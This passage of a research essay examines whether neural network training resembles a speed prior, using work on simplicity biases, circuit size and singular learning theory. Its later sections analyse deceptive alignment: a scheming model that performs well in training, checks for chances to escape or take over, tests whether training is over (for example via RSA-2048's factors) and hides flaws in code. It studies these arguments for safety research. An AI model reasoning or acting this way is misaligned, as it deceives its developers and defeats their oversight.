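Here $\sigma_i^*$ is the strength's target value. Suppose two strengths start at 0.01 and have targets of 12 and 3. With $N=1$, each gets halfway to its target after about 0.69 units of time. With $N=2$, the strength with target 12 gets halfway after 0.59 units, when the other is still at 2% of its target. The other gets halfway after 1.90 units.

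If the large strengths are enough to fit the training data, training can end before the small ones have grown, which leaves a solution with few active parts. This requires small starting values, but they don't need to be nearly as small in deeper models. Suppose one target is 10% larger than another, and the larger strength should reach 90% of its target before the smaller reaches 10%. Gissin and colleagues prove bounds that require a model with $N=2$ to start below about a ten-billionth of the smaller target. With $N=3$, the limit is between a ten-millionth and a ten-thousandth.

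When the model is a product of $N$ matrices, the same process favours matrices of low rank, whose outputs vary in only a few independent directions. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) credits Huh and colleagues, among others, with showing that deep networks are biased toward low-rank solutions. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, but if its rank is 5, it can be stored as two thin matrices with about 5,100 entries in total, and multiplying a vector by them takes about 5,100 multiplications. Low rank is therefore equally consistent with a bias toward short descriptions and a bias toward little compute.

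Low rank doesn't always go with small weights, though. Morwani and colleagues cite examples by Razin and Cohen in which training minimises a matrix's rank while driving the sum of its strengths to infinity. The weights must therefore grow without limit as the solution gets simpler.

The simplest solution also isn't always the one a network learns first. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that early in training, a network with small starting weights learns features that point in only a few directions. On data with an XOR-like pattern, its simplicity bias gets stronger as training continues. They suggest that features from the middle of training may work better on new kinds of data, and their experiments on images support this.

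### Small weights and few layers

In a residual network, a layer whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged, so skipping a layer adds nothing to the weight decay penalty.

But small weights don't always favour solutions in which fewer layers do any work. Suppose a layer reads a positive signal with weight $v$ and writes it back with weight $u$, so that it adds $uv$ times the signal. For a given $uv$, the sum of the squared weights, $u^2+v^2$, is smallest when the two weights are equal, so adding $s$ times the signal requires a sum of at least $2s$. The size of a layer's weights therefore limits how much it can add.

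| Job | Cost with one layer | Cost with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Add three copies of the original signal | 6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Multiply the signal by 8 | 14 (adds seven copies) | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 (each layer doubles it) |

Spreading a task over several layers doesn't change the weight norm if each layer works independently on the original signal. But if each layer builds on the one before, three layers need less than half the norm that one layer does. A preference for small weights can therefore favour either shallow or deep solutions, depending on the task. Real networks also normalise their signals, which weakens the advantage from repeated amplification.

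### Training as a search for small circuits

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) offers the theory closest to a bias toward low compute. It argues that training a residual network approximately finds the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that fits the data. If approximating a function to within an error $\epsilon$ takes a number of gates proportional to $\epsilon^{-\gamma}$, then $\gamma$ measures how hard the function is. With $\gamma = 3$, halving the error takes eight times as many gates.

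The theory covers functions with $\gamma$ above 2, which Jacot calls "harder than Monte Carlo". Halving the error of an average estimated from random samples takes four times as many samples, which corresponds to $\gamma = 2$. For harder functions, one can approximate an average of many functions by sampling a few of them, using many rough circuits and only a few accurate ones. The average needs a circuit not much larger than those of the functions being averaged. The set of functions with small circuits is therefore roughly convex, meaning that it also contains blends of its members. Finding the smallest circuit normally requires a nearly exhaustive search, but convex problems are much better suited to improvement in small steps. Jacot estimates from the rate at which language models improve with data that their $\gamma$ is far above 2.

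To connect circuits with networks, Jacot starts from a measure that multiplies the size of each weight by the output's sensitivity to it:

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i|\,\lVert \partial_{\theta_i} f_\theta\rVert.$$

If this measure is small, one can remove most of the connections with little effect on the output, leaving about $R_{\text{lin}}^2/\epsilon^2$ of them for an allowed error of $\epsilon$. With a measure of 10 and an allowed error of 0.1, about 10,000 connections remain, however large the network was. The proof, which uses a more complicated version of the measure, shows that a network with a low measure can be computed by a small circuit, and that a function with a small circuit can be computed by a network with a low measure.

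The two bounds don't quite match. In the worst case, turning a circuit into a network and back squares the number of gates, so 1,000 gates could become a million. The theorem also assumes that networks can be as deep and wide as necessary and, in effect, that the function doesn't change too abruptly. Its measure also differs from the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. Most importantly, Jacot shows that a network with a low measure needs little computation, but leaves proving that gradient descent minimises the measure to future work.

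Circuit size counts total compute, not serial depth. One side of the theorem, however, uses a count that charges extra for depth. If layer $\ell$ of the circuit has $n_\ell$ gates, the count is

$$\Big(\sum_\ell n_\ell^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

A thousand gates count as 1,000 if they are all in one layer, about 3,160 if they are in ten layers of 100, and about 31,600 if they form a chain of a thousand layers. If this penalty for depth were real, it would support a bias toward parallel computation, but Jacot suspects that it is only a by-product of the proof.

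A program with a short description can need a large circuit if it runs for many steps. For example, a program that applies one rule a million times can be very short, but its circuit contains a million copies of the rule. On a smaller scale, networks that chain facts sometimes have to store the same fact twice, once in their early layers and again in their later ones.

### Does running time enter the geometry of the loss?

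Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains a preference for simplicity by how much of the weight space lies close to a solution. The volume of weights whose loss is within $t$ of the solution's shrinks roughly as $t^\lambda$ as $t$ falls, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight $w$, $\lambda$ is 1/2 if the loss is $w^2$ and 1/4 if the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom. Cutting $t$ by a factor of 10,000 therefore shrinks the volume by a factor of 100 for $w^2$ and 10 for $w^4$.

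The theory describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it on $n$ examples. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower $\lambda$ becomes more probable by a factor of about $n$ for each unit of difference in $\lambda$. After a million examples, a solution with $\lambda = 10$ is roughly $10^{60}$ times as likely as one with $\lambda = 20$.

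This preference is related to description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that one can encode data using a network so that the excess length of the code depends on the learning coefficient. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect it to the Solomonoff distribution $M$, which adds up the weights of all programs that produce some data and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. For data $X^n$ consisting of $n$ examples,

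$$-\log M(X^n) \le nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $L_n(w_0)$ is the loss of the best weights. They prove this by constructing a single program that picks weights at random, with more and more precision, and generates data from them. Because this program is one of those in the sum, it sets an upper limit on the code length, though a shorter code may exist. Running time plays no part. A program has the same weight whether it takes ten steps or ten billion.

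Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, turn the code of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, into a point in a continuous space by allowing each entry of the code to be misread with some probability. The loss around that point depends on which misreadings change the machine's answer. The loss can therefore have a different shape around two programs that compute the same function, and Bayesian learning can favour one over the other. For example, the loss is flatter around a program that corrects its own errors.

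This is more relevant to speed than a measure that depends only on outputs. But Murfet and Troiani run every machine for the same fixed number of steps, so finishing sooner gives a program no direct advantage. A program that uses an instruction more often might have more chances to go wrong. But in the simplest case, this would make the loss steeper without changing its shape, and $\lambda$ would stay the same.

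Goodfire's post treats time only as a limit. It considers learning over all programs that finish within a set time and amount of memory, and shows that the total error is at most that of any such program plus the program's length in bits. Within the limit, fast programs have no advantage over slow ones. The post derives a similar bound for neural networks, in which the share of the weight space that computes nearly the same function replaces program length. The claim that networks and programs favour the same functions remains a conjecture, and Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for some architectures.

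These results all describe Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. Bayesian learning could favour shallow solutions indirectly, because a solution that leaves whole layers unused may leave more weights free to vary. But this advantage depends on how many weights a solution uses, not how many steps it takes. A calculation that uses 100 weights in each of ten layers would leave more weights free than one that uses 5,000 weights in a single layer.

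### What each bias predicts

The table compares the main findings with five possible biases. "Yes" means the bias predicts the finding, and "no" means it predicts the opposite. A dash means it predicts neither, or that the answer depends on how one counts. A finding separates the biases if it counts against at least one of them, or if at least one could not have produced it.

| Finding | Few steps | Low compute | Short description | Small norm | Learned first | Separates them? |
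|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks classify by texture | yes | yes | – | – | yes | no |
| Hermann and Lampinen's networks favour shape over texture | no | no | – | – | yes | yes |
| Networks rely on the larger of two signals that take equal work to read | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Networks use a feature with five bands and ignore those with seven | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
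| Llama3-8B adds with thousands of rules | yes | no | no | – | yes | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B adds months in two steps instead of one | no | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| A general solution replaces a memorised one | – | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Memorisation returns when the dataset shrinks | – | – | – | yes | no | yes |
| Networks chain isolated facts once their halves share weights | no | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
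| Two-layer in-context learning persists when a one-layer strategy is equally good | no | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Image classifiers separate the classes by about the eighth layer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A larger Qwen model spreads its computation over its extra layers | no | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Random networks compute simple functions | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes |

Shah and colleagues, who reported the result on bands, also trained networks on data with one five-band feature and several seven-band ones. One hidden layer can compute either kind, so using the five-band feature would not have taken fewer steps.

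Only one row, the bag of rules for arithmetic, supports a bias toward few steps and counts against biases toward low compute and short descriptions. But networks may simply learn such rules sooner. A "no" means only that a bias was absent or too weak to decide the outcome, since training can have several biases at once. The rows on language models are weaker tests than the others because those models never fit their training text perfectly.

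The dashes beside the return of memorisation mean the outcome is uncertain. A lookup table with fewer entries is shorter and takes fewer operations, so a bias toward short descriptions or low compute could also bring memorisation back. That depends on how long the network's own version of the general method is and how much compute it uses, both of which are surely greater than for the schoolbook algorithm.

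### An experiment that changes only the number of steps

To test for a preference for fewer steps, an experiment needs two circuits that compute the same function with the same weight norm but different serial depth. Lookups in a chain make this possible. Take 100 items and four random permutations, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_4$, each of which assigns every item a different item from the same set. The network receives an item $x$ and has to output four answers:

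$$y_1 = \pi_1(x),\quad y_2 = \pi_2(y_1),\quad y_3 = \pi_3(y_2),\quad y_4 = \pi_4(y_3).$$

A serial circuit computes each of the four answers from the one before, so it needs four layers. A parallel circuit computes all four directly from $x$ in one layer by storing the combined permutations, such as the one that maps $x$ to $y_3$. Combining random permutations gives another random permutation, so each circuit stores four permutations of about 525 bits each. Both can use the same number of neurons and weights of the same size, and both give the right answers for all 100 possible inputs.

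Training from random weights wouldn't fairly test for a preference between the two circuits, because the serial circuit's later lookups are useless until the earlier ones work. The researchers should instead set the weights by hand so that both circuits are present and contribute equally to each answer, then continue training with weight decay. They could hold the total norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every update, as Khanh and colleagues did in their grokking experiments. They should also normalise the signals that each lookup reads, since otherwise the serial circuit could reduce its weight norm by amplifying its signal from layer to layer.

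Activation patching would show which circuit the network uses, because replacing the internal representation of $y_1$ with that of another item will change the later answers only in the serial circuit.

If training favours few steps, the parallel circuit should grow and the serial one should fade, and faster with a chain of eight lookups than with two. If it instead favours low compute, short descriptions or small weights, there should be no consistent change. Repeating the experiment from random weights would then show how much the order of learning adds.

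If the serial circuit did fade, the cause might be its sensitivity to noise rather than its length. An error in the first lookup spoils every later answer in the serial circuit but only one in the parallel circuit, so noisy training could harm the serial circuit more. Varying the noise, for instance by changing the batch size, would test this.

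## Does training behave like a speed prior?

Arguments about scheming often compare training to a speed prior, a probability distribution that gives less weight to longer or slower programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in 2002 as a tool for predicting data. It specifies how much weight a slow program loses, so we can compare that penalty with what happens in a neural network.

### What a speed prior charges for time

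The Solomonoff distribution weights programs only by their length, and nobody can compute it exactly, partly because some programs never stop. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) presents the speed prior as a similar distribution that is easier to compute because it accounts for each program's running time.

Schmidhuber's definition starts from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, a program of $\ell$ bits gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so shorter programs get more time, and every program's time doubles from one phase to the next. A program that needs $t$ steps first finishes in phase

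$$i \approx \ell + \log_2 t.$$

This sum, the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, is a natural measure of complexity. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 20, and so does a 20-bit program that needs one step. Doubling the running time adds as much to the sum as making the program one bit longer. Schmidhuber's full prior counts length about twice, so time matters even less in it than in this sum. His paper's title, as cited in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), calls the prior "a new simplicity measure".

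The table applies this measure to addition modulo 113, using the earlier estimates for the lookup table and the schoolbook algorithm. The last two rows are hypothetical programs as short as the algorithm but much slower.

| Solution | Length (bits) | Steps | Cost of time (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 87,000 | 1 | 0 | 87,000 |
| Schoolbook algorithm | 160 | 3 | 1.6 | 162 |
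| Slow program | 160 | a million | 20 | 180 |
| Very slow program | 160 | a trillion | 40 | 200 |

The algorithm would have to run for about $2^{86,840}$ steps before this penalty favoured the table. A speed prior favours storing an answer over calculating it only when the answer is short and the calculation is enormous. For example, it favours storing a 50-bit answer over running a program that takes $2^{100}$ steps to find it.

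This prior would also switch from memorisation to the general algorithm with far fewer training examples than networks need. Memorising each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so the prior favours the algorithm from 24 training examples onward. Varma and colleagues' networks needed around 2,000 to reach about 70% test accuracy from random weights. The prior could still match the networks if a network needs about 13,600 bits to express the algorithm, 85 times as many as Python does. But the match would then be due to length, since running time adds almost nothing to either solution's score under the prior.

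AI safety researchers often use "speed prior" more loosely, for any preference for less computation. Such a preference can have the opposite effect if it ignores program length. A commenter on Shavit's forum post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argued that a pure speed prior would produce only a lookup table of the training data. Shavit agreed that a pure speed prior is useless, but was interested in a mixture of speed and simplicity.

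### A cap instead of a charge

A network with a fixed number of layers $L$ treats time differently. If $C$ stands for everything else that training penalises, such as large weights, the cost of a solution is roughly

$$\begin{cases} C & \text{if the solution fits in } L \text{ layers,}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Using 12 layers instead of three adds no penalty if $C$ is the same, but the speed prior would add a two-bit penalty for taking four times as many steps. Going from 12 layers to 13 would add only about 0.1 bits under the speed prior, but it is impossible in a 12-layer network.

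Shavit argues that the pressure toward speed comes from developers. With a fixed computing budget, a developer who doubles the computation per training example can train on only half as many examples, which is a reason to choose the smallest amount of computation that works well. This preference for speed affects which network the developer chooses, but gradient descent can then use all of the computation available. A commenter suggested letting the network learn when to stop, by weighting the output of each round of computation by the probability that the network stops there. Shavit replied that the later rounds could produce larger outputs to make up for their lower weight.

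In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives a reason for developers not to favour speed too strongly. He cites an experiment that varied the size of translation models. The smallest models that fitted the training data had the worst test performance of any size, and larger ones did better again. He concludes that simple solutions generalise and fast ones don't. But the experiment varied the size of the models' internal representations, which changes both the number of parameters and the amount of computation, so it can't distinguish a preference for speed from a preference for few parameters. It also provides little evidence about serial depth. Carlsmith notes Rohin Shah's point that current models don't fit their training data, so they may not be in the range where this comparison applies.

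### When harder thinking takes more tokens

The amount of computation does vary when a model writes out its reasoning, because each token takes another forward pass. Developers usually train this reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a long response scores as well as a short one with the same answer. A built-in preference for less computation in training should then make responses shorter, as long as this doesn't reduce accuracy.

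The best-known result points against a speed prior. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained purely by reinforcement learning, grew longer during training, and linked this to the model's growing ability to solve hard problems. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes that finding, but in its own experiments with Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B the median response became shorter. Early in training, these models wrote long, sometimes repetitive chains of reasoning that could use up the token limit before they reached an answer, so shorter responses may simply have helped them finish.

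Responses often get shorter during reinforcement learning, even without a length penalty. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning made responses much shorter, especially early in training, without reducing accuracy. It also finds that correct responses tend to be shorter than incorrect ones across models and benchmarks, with or without reinforcement learning. One reason may be that a longer response gives a model more chances to reach a dead end, such as endless repetition, from which it is unlikely to recover. Shorter responses would then earn higher scores because they fail less often, regardless of how much computation they use.

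The scoring method can even reverse the trend. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary training that rewarded only the outcome made responses shrink almost to nothing, as the model learned to answer without intermediate reasoning. The paper's own scoring method made responses grow without limit unless it included a length penalty, which kept their length stable.

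The clearest evidence against a built-in preference for less computation comes from questions that a model always answers correctly. A common training method compares each response with the others to the same question. If $r_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $\bar r$ the average, the push on that response is proportional to

$$r_i - \bar r.$$

If three of four responses to a question are right, each right one gets 0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75. If all four are right, each gets 0, so training on that question doesn't push the model toward longer or shorter responses, or toward any other change. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses to such questions still grew longer during reinforcement learning, on training questions and on new ones. It suggests that hard questions teach the model to use certain reasoning words more often, and that these words then trigger extra reasoning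 on easy questions too. Any preference for less computation was too weak to prevent this.

*Logic-RL* (2025) likewise treats changes in response length as a probable by-product of training. It compared two models trained from the same starting point with the same algorithm, but with different settings and question difficulty, and found that longer responses didn't reliably come with better reasoning.

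Developers can add the missing preference for short responses. *Leash* (2025) adjusts a length penalty automatically during training, and the average response to competition mathematics problems fell from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. By the formula above, that reduction amounts to only about 1.4 bits. The results on length therefore can't rule out a preference as weak as the one in Schmidhuber's prior, but they count against a strong one.

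### What a schemer has to work out

Carlsmith lists three kinds of reasoning that a scheming model needs and other models don't.

- It has to decide to do well in training. Starting from a goal that lies beyond the current task, it must work out that good behaviour now will protect that goal or help it gain power later.
- It has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over, often enough to catch a real opportunity and accurately enough to avoid traps set by the developers.
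- It may also undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and it then has to avoid getting caught.

The third is optional, and a model that skips it can behave exactly like one that only wants a high score until an opportunity arrives. Carlsmith thinks deciding to do well in training could be quite easy. Checking for opportunities looks harder to him, at least for closely monitored models not far above human level. He compares it to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police regularly set traps. Too much checking takes capacity away from the task and lowers the model's score, while too little may make it miss its chance.

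Carlsmith then roughly estimates how much computation the first kind uses. He imagines a model with 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 sequential steps, and supposes that it spends at least ten steps deciding to do well in training, without making progress on the task. That uses about 0.1% of the computation. A scheming model may also have a simpler goal, because any long-term goal will do, whereas an honest model has to represent what its developers want. Carlsmith estimates that this saves no more than a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. He finds it strange to suppose that this saving would outweigh the 0.1% of extra computation.

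This compares percentages of two different things, and the speed prior's formula gives a different answer. Running for 0.1% longer adds a penalty of $\log_2 1.001$, or about 0.0014 bits. A millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters, which is a million bits even at one bit each. Carlsmith mentions other rough calculations that put the advantage at around 100 parameters, but 100 bits is still far more than 0.0014. So if training behaved like Schmidhuber's prior, it would hardly penalise a schemer's extra reasoning and would strongly favour the simpler goal.

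In a real network, if the extra reasoning takes up layers that the model needs for its task, the model will do the task worse, and ordinary training will penalise it. How much worse depends on what counts as a step. Yao and colleagues' networks needed roughly one layer for each fact in a chain. If each of a schemer's ten steps also took one layer, they would use 1% of a 1,000-layer network and 12.5% of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. But a model could avoid much of the lost performance by doing the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, as Carlsmith acknowledges, or by storing the conclusion in its weights or a memory. Stored conclusions take up space, and Carlsmith suggests that training might keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it.

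He says the advantages and disadvantages could all be "in the noise" compared with other factors, such as how much room the model gets for written reasoning or when developers stop training. His best guess is still that a schemer loses more from the extra reasoning than it gains from a simpler goal.

### Simplicity against speed

Hubinger weighs the same two factors and reaches the opposite conclusion. He compares three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training.

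| Kind of model | What its weights must specify | What it works out while running |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | the whole training goal | how to achieve it |
| Corrigibly aligned | where to find out what the developers want | what they want, and how to achieve it |
| Deceptively aligned | any long-term goal | that it should pursue the training goal for now, what that goal is, and how to achieve it |

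The deceptive model needs the fewest bits to describe its goal, and that number doesn't grow when the developers want a more complicated goal. But it has to reason a little more each time it runs. Hubinger expects training to favour simplicity over speed, because developers keep building larger models, which have more room to run simple but slow algorithms.

This argument depends on training selecting solutions by their final properties, so that similar runs reach similar solutions. He calls this low path dependence and leans slightly toward it, citing grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues. If the order in which a model learns things matters more, the outcome depends on which steps improve performance fastest, rather than on the speed or simplicity of the final solution. Much of the evidence on small networks fits that alternative at least as well, since networks often kept the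 solution they learned first. Grokking is a partial exception, because a general solution replaced the memorised one, but this happened because of the memorised solution's weights, and the general solution was no faster.

Hubinger also thinks a preference for low average computation might avoid this problem. If a model writes out its reasoning and uses only as much as each question needs, easy questions give no reason for the extra steps that deception requires, although hard questions might. The results on response length show that this preference doesn't arise by itself, so a developer would have to add a penalty. Hubinger warns that each forward pass could still contain deceptive reasoning, because a penalty on written tokens doesn't limit the computation inside a pass.

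### Storing a goal or working it out

Shavit's case for speed is more detailed. It compares three simplified programs, all of which can plan.

| Program | What it stores | Extra work each time it runs | Compared with the honest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | a close stand-in for the training goal | none | – |
| Simple deceptive | the simplest possible goal | works out that it should do well in training, and what training rewards | shorter, slower |
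| Fast deceptive | the simplest goal, the stand-in, and a test of whether it is still in training | runs the test | slightly longer, slightly slower |

A deceptive program could test whether training is over by checking whether anyone has found the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that developers couldn't fake the answer during training. The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so neither a preference for short programs nor a preference for fast ones would produce it. The outcome then depends on whether training penalises storing the training goal more than working it out again every time.

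Shavit's intuition is that storing a fact takes less computation than finding it by search, because search means considering several wrong candidates. Chess programs offer some support, since a few years of better rules of thumb improved play as much as an exponential increase in computing power.

Whether this is right depends on how time is converted into bits. Suppose the goal takes 20 bits to store. A program that can recognise the right goal could instead find it by trying all $2^{20}$ possibilities, about a million. If every step adds a fixed penalty, storing the goal is penalised much less than searching for it, as Shavit expects. But under the speed prior a million steps add 20 bits, the same as storing the goal, and any faster search adds fewer. If the program already runs for a billion steps, a million more add only about 0.0014 bits. Combining speed with simplicity therefore disfavours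 deception only if time is penalised far more heavily than in Schmidhuber's prior.

A commenter raised a different problem, that a capable model may need to work out what people want in order to do its task well. The deceptive program would then avoid storing the training goal and take almost no extra time. Shavit replied that an honest model could use the same shortcut if its goal were simply to find out what is wanted in its environment and do it.

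Shavit also proposes a way to create the preference deliberately. Developers would start with very little computation per action and increase it in small steps until the model performs well. The honest program should fit within the limit first, because the deceptive one must do the same work and more. This works only if each step is smaller than the extra computation the deceptive program needs. If Carlsmith's 0.1% is right, even 1% steps would be too large. It also fails if the model keeps a memory between tasks, since it could then work out its strategy once and reuse it.

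### The claim that training already prefers minimal depth

A commenter on a 2022 forum post about speed priors asked whether such proposals were partly redundant. The commenter wrote that several lines of research indicate that gradient descent is already biased toward minimal depth, so the most direct way to adjust a network's preference for speed would be to find the cause of that bias and change it.

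The best evidence that training favours minimal depth comes from image classifiers that finish separating their classes by about the eighth layer. Even if this reflects a real bias, the bias is toward separating the classes early, and the remaining layers still run. A scheming model could do its extra reasoning in those layers, or alongside the task in earlier ones. A bias toward minimal depth would affect scheming only if it also discouraged computation that the task doesn't need, which the classifier experiments didn't test.

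### How far the findings carry over

The architecture and loss of a standard transformer put no penalty on computation inside a forward pass, whatever the model's size. The experiments on which solution a network learns are harder to apply to scheming, because they mostly compare two complete ways of doing a narrow task, such as a lookup table and a rotation, in networks small enough to study. A schemer would do its task in much the same way as an honest model, with a little added reasoning.

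A closer comparison is Llama-3.1-8B, which adds months in two steps instead of one, apparently because it could reuse a circuit it already had for ordinary sums. A capable model would presumably already have circuits for planning and for predicting what people want, so scheming might need few new ones. But this is one case, and the extra step helped the model get the right answer, whereas a schemer's reasoning about its own future wouldn't.

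When Curth and colleagues fully fine-tuned models on family-tree puzzles, the models spread their work over more of their layers and then failed on longer puzzles, possibly because they had no layers left. A model short of layers would have less room for reasoning that doesn't improve its answers. Developers rarely train a large general model so intensively on one narrow task, and its layers may be less crowded on most inputs.

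None of the experiments involves a model with goals, and none is precise enough to detect a 0.1% difference in computation. In Murali and colleagues' test with the white patch, accuracy varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. A preference could be strong enough to determine whether a network uses texture or shape and still have no measurable effect when the difference is only ten extra steps.

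### The best case for each side

The best argument that training resembles a speed prior is that several indirect pressures could together favour models that do little unnecessary reasoning, even if none of them alone amounts to a preference for speed. The number of layers limits sequential computation, and solutions compete for those layers. Networks often learn solutions with few steps first, such as rules of thumb for arithmetic. Developers also choose the smallest amount of computation that works and sometimes penalise long responses.

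The case against it is stronger. These pressures act through lost accuracy, the order of learning and the developers' choices, so they disappear when a model has spare layers and the extra reasoning doesn't lower its score. A speed prior would still penalise every additional step. Response length grew even on questions where reinforcement learning exerted no pressure, and two-layer in-context learning survived when a one-layer strategy was equally good. The speed prior itself penalises time so weakly that it would barely disfavour a schemer. A preference for simple solutions under a fixed limit on depth describes a standard network better than a speed prior does.

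The argument that scheming is too slow therefore needs a reason why extra reasoning would lower the model's score. The argument is most plausible for small models under heavy pressure, for schemers that actively sabotage their developers' work, and for models that have to plan in writing under a length penalty. It is least plausible for a large model that has already learned to do well in training and needs only a few parallel steps to check whether anything has changed.
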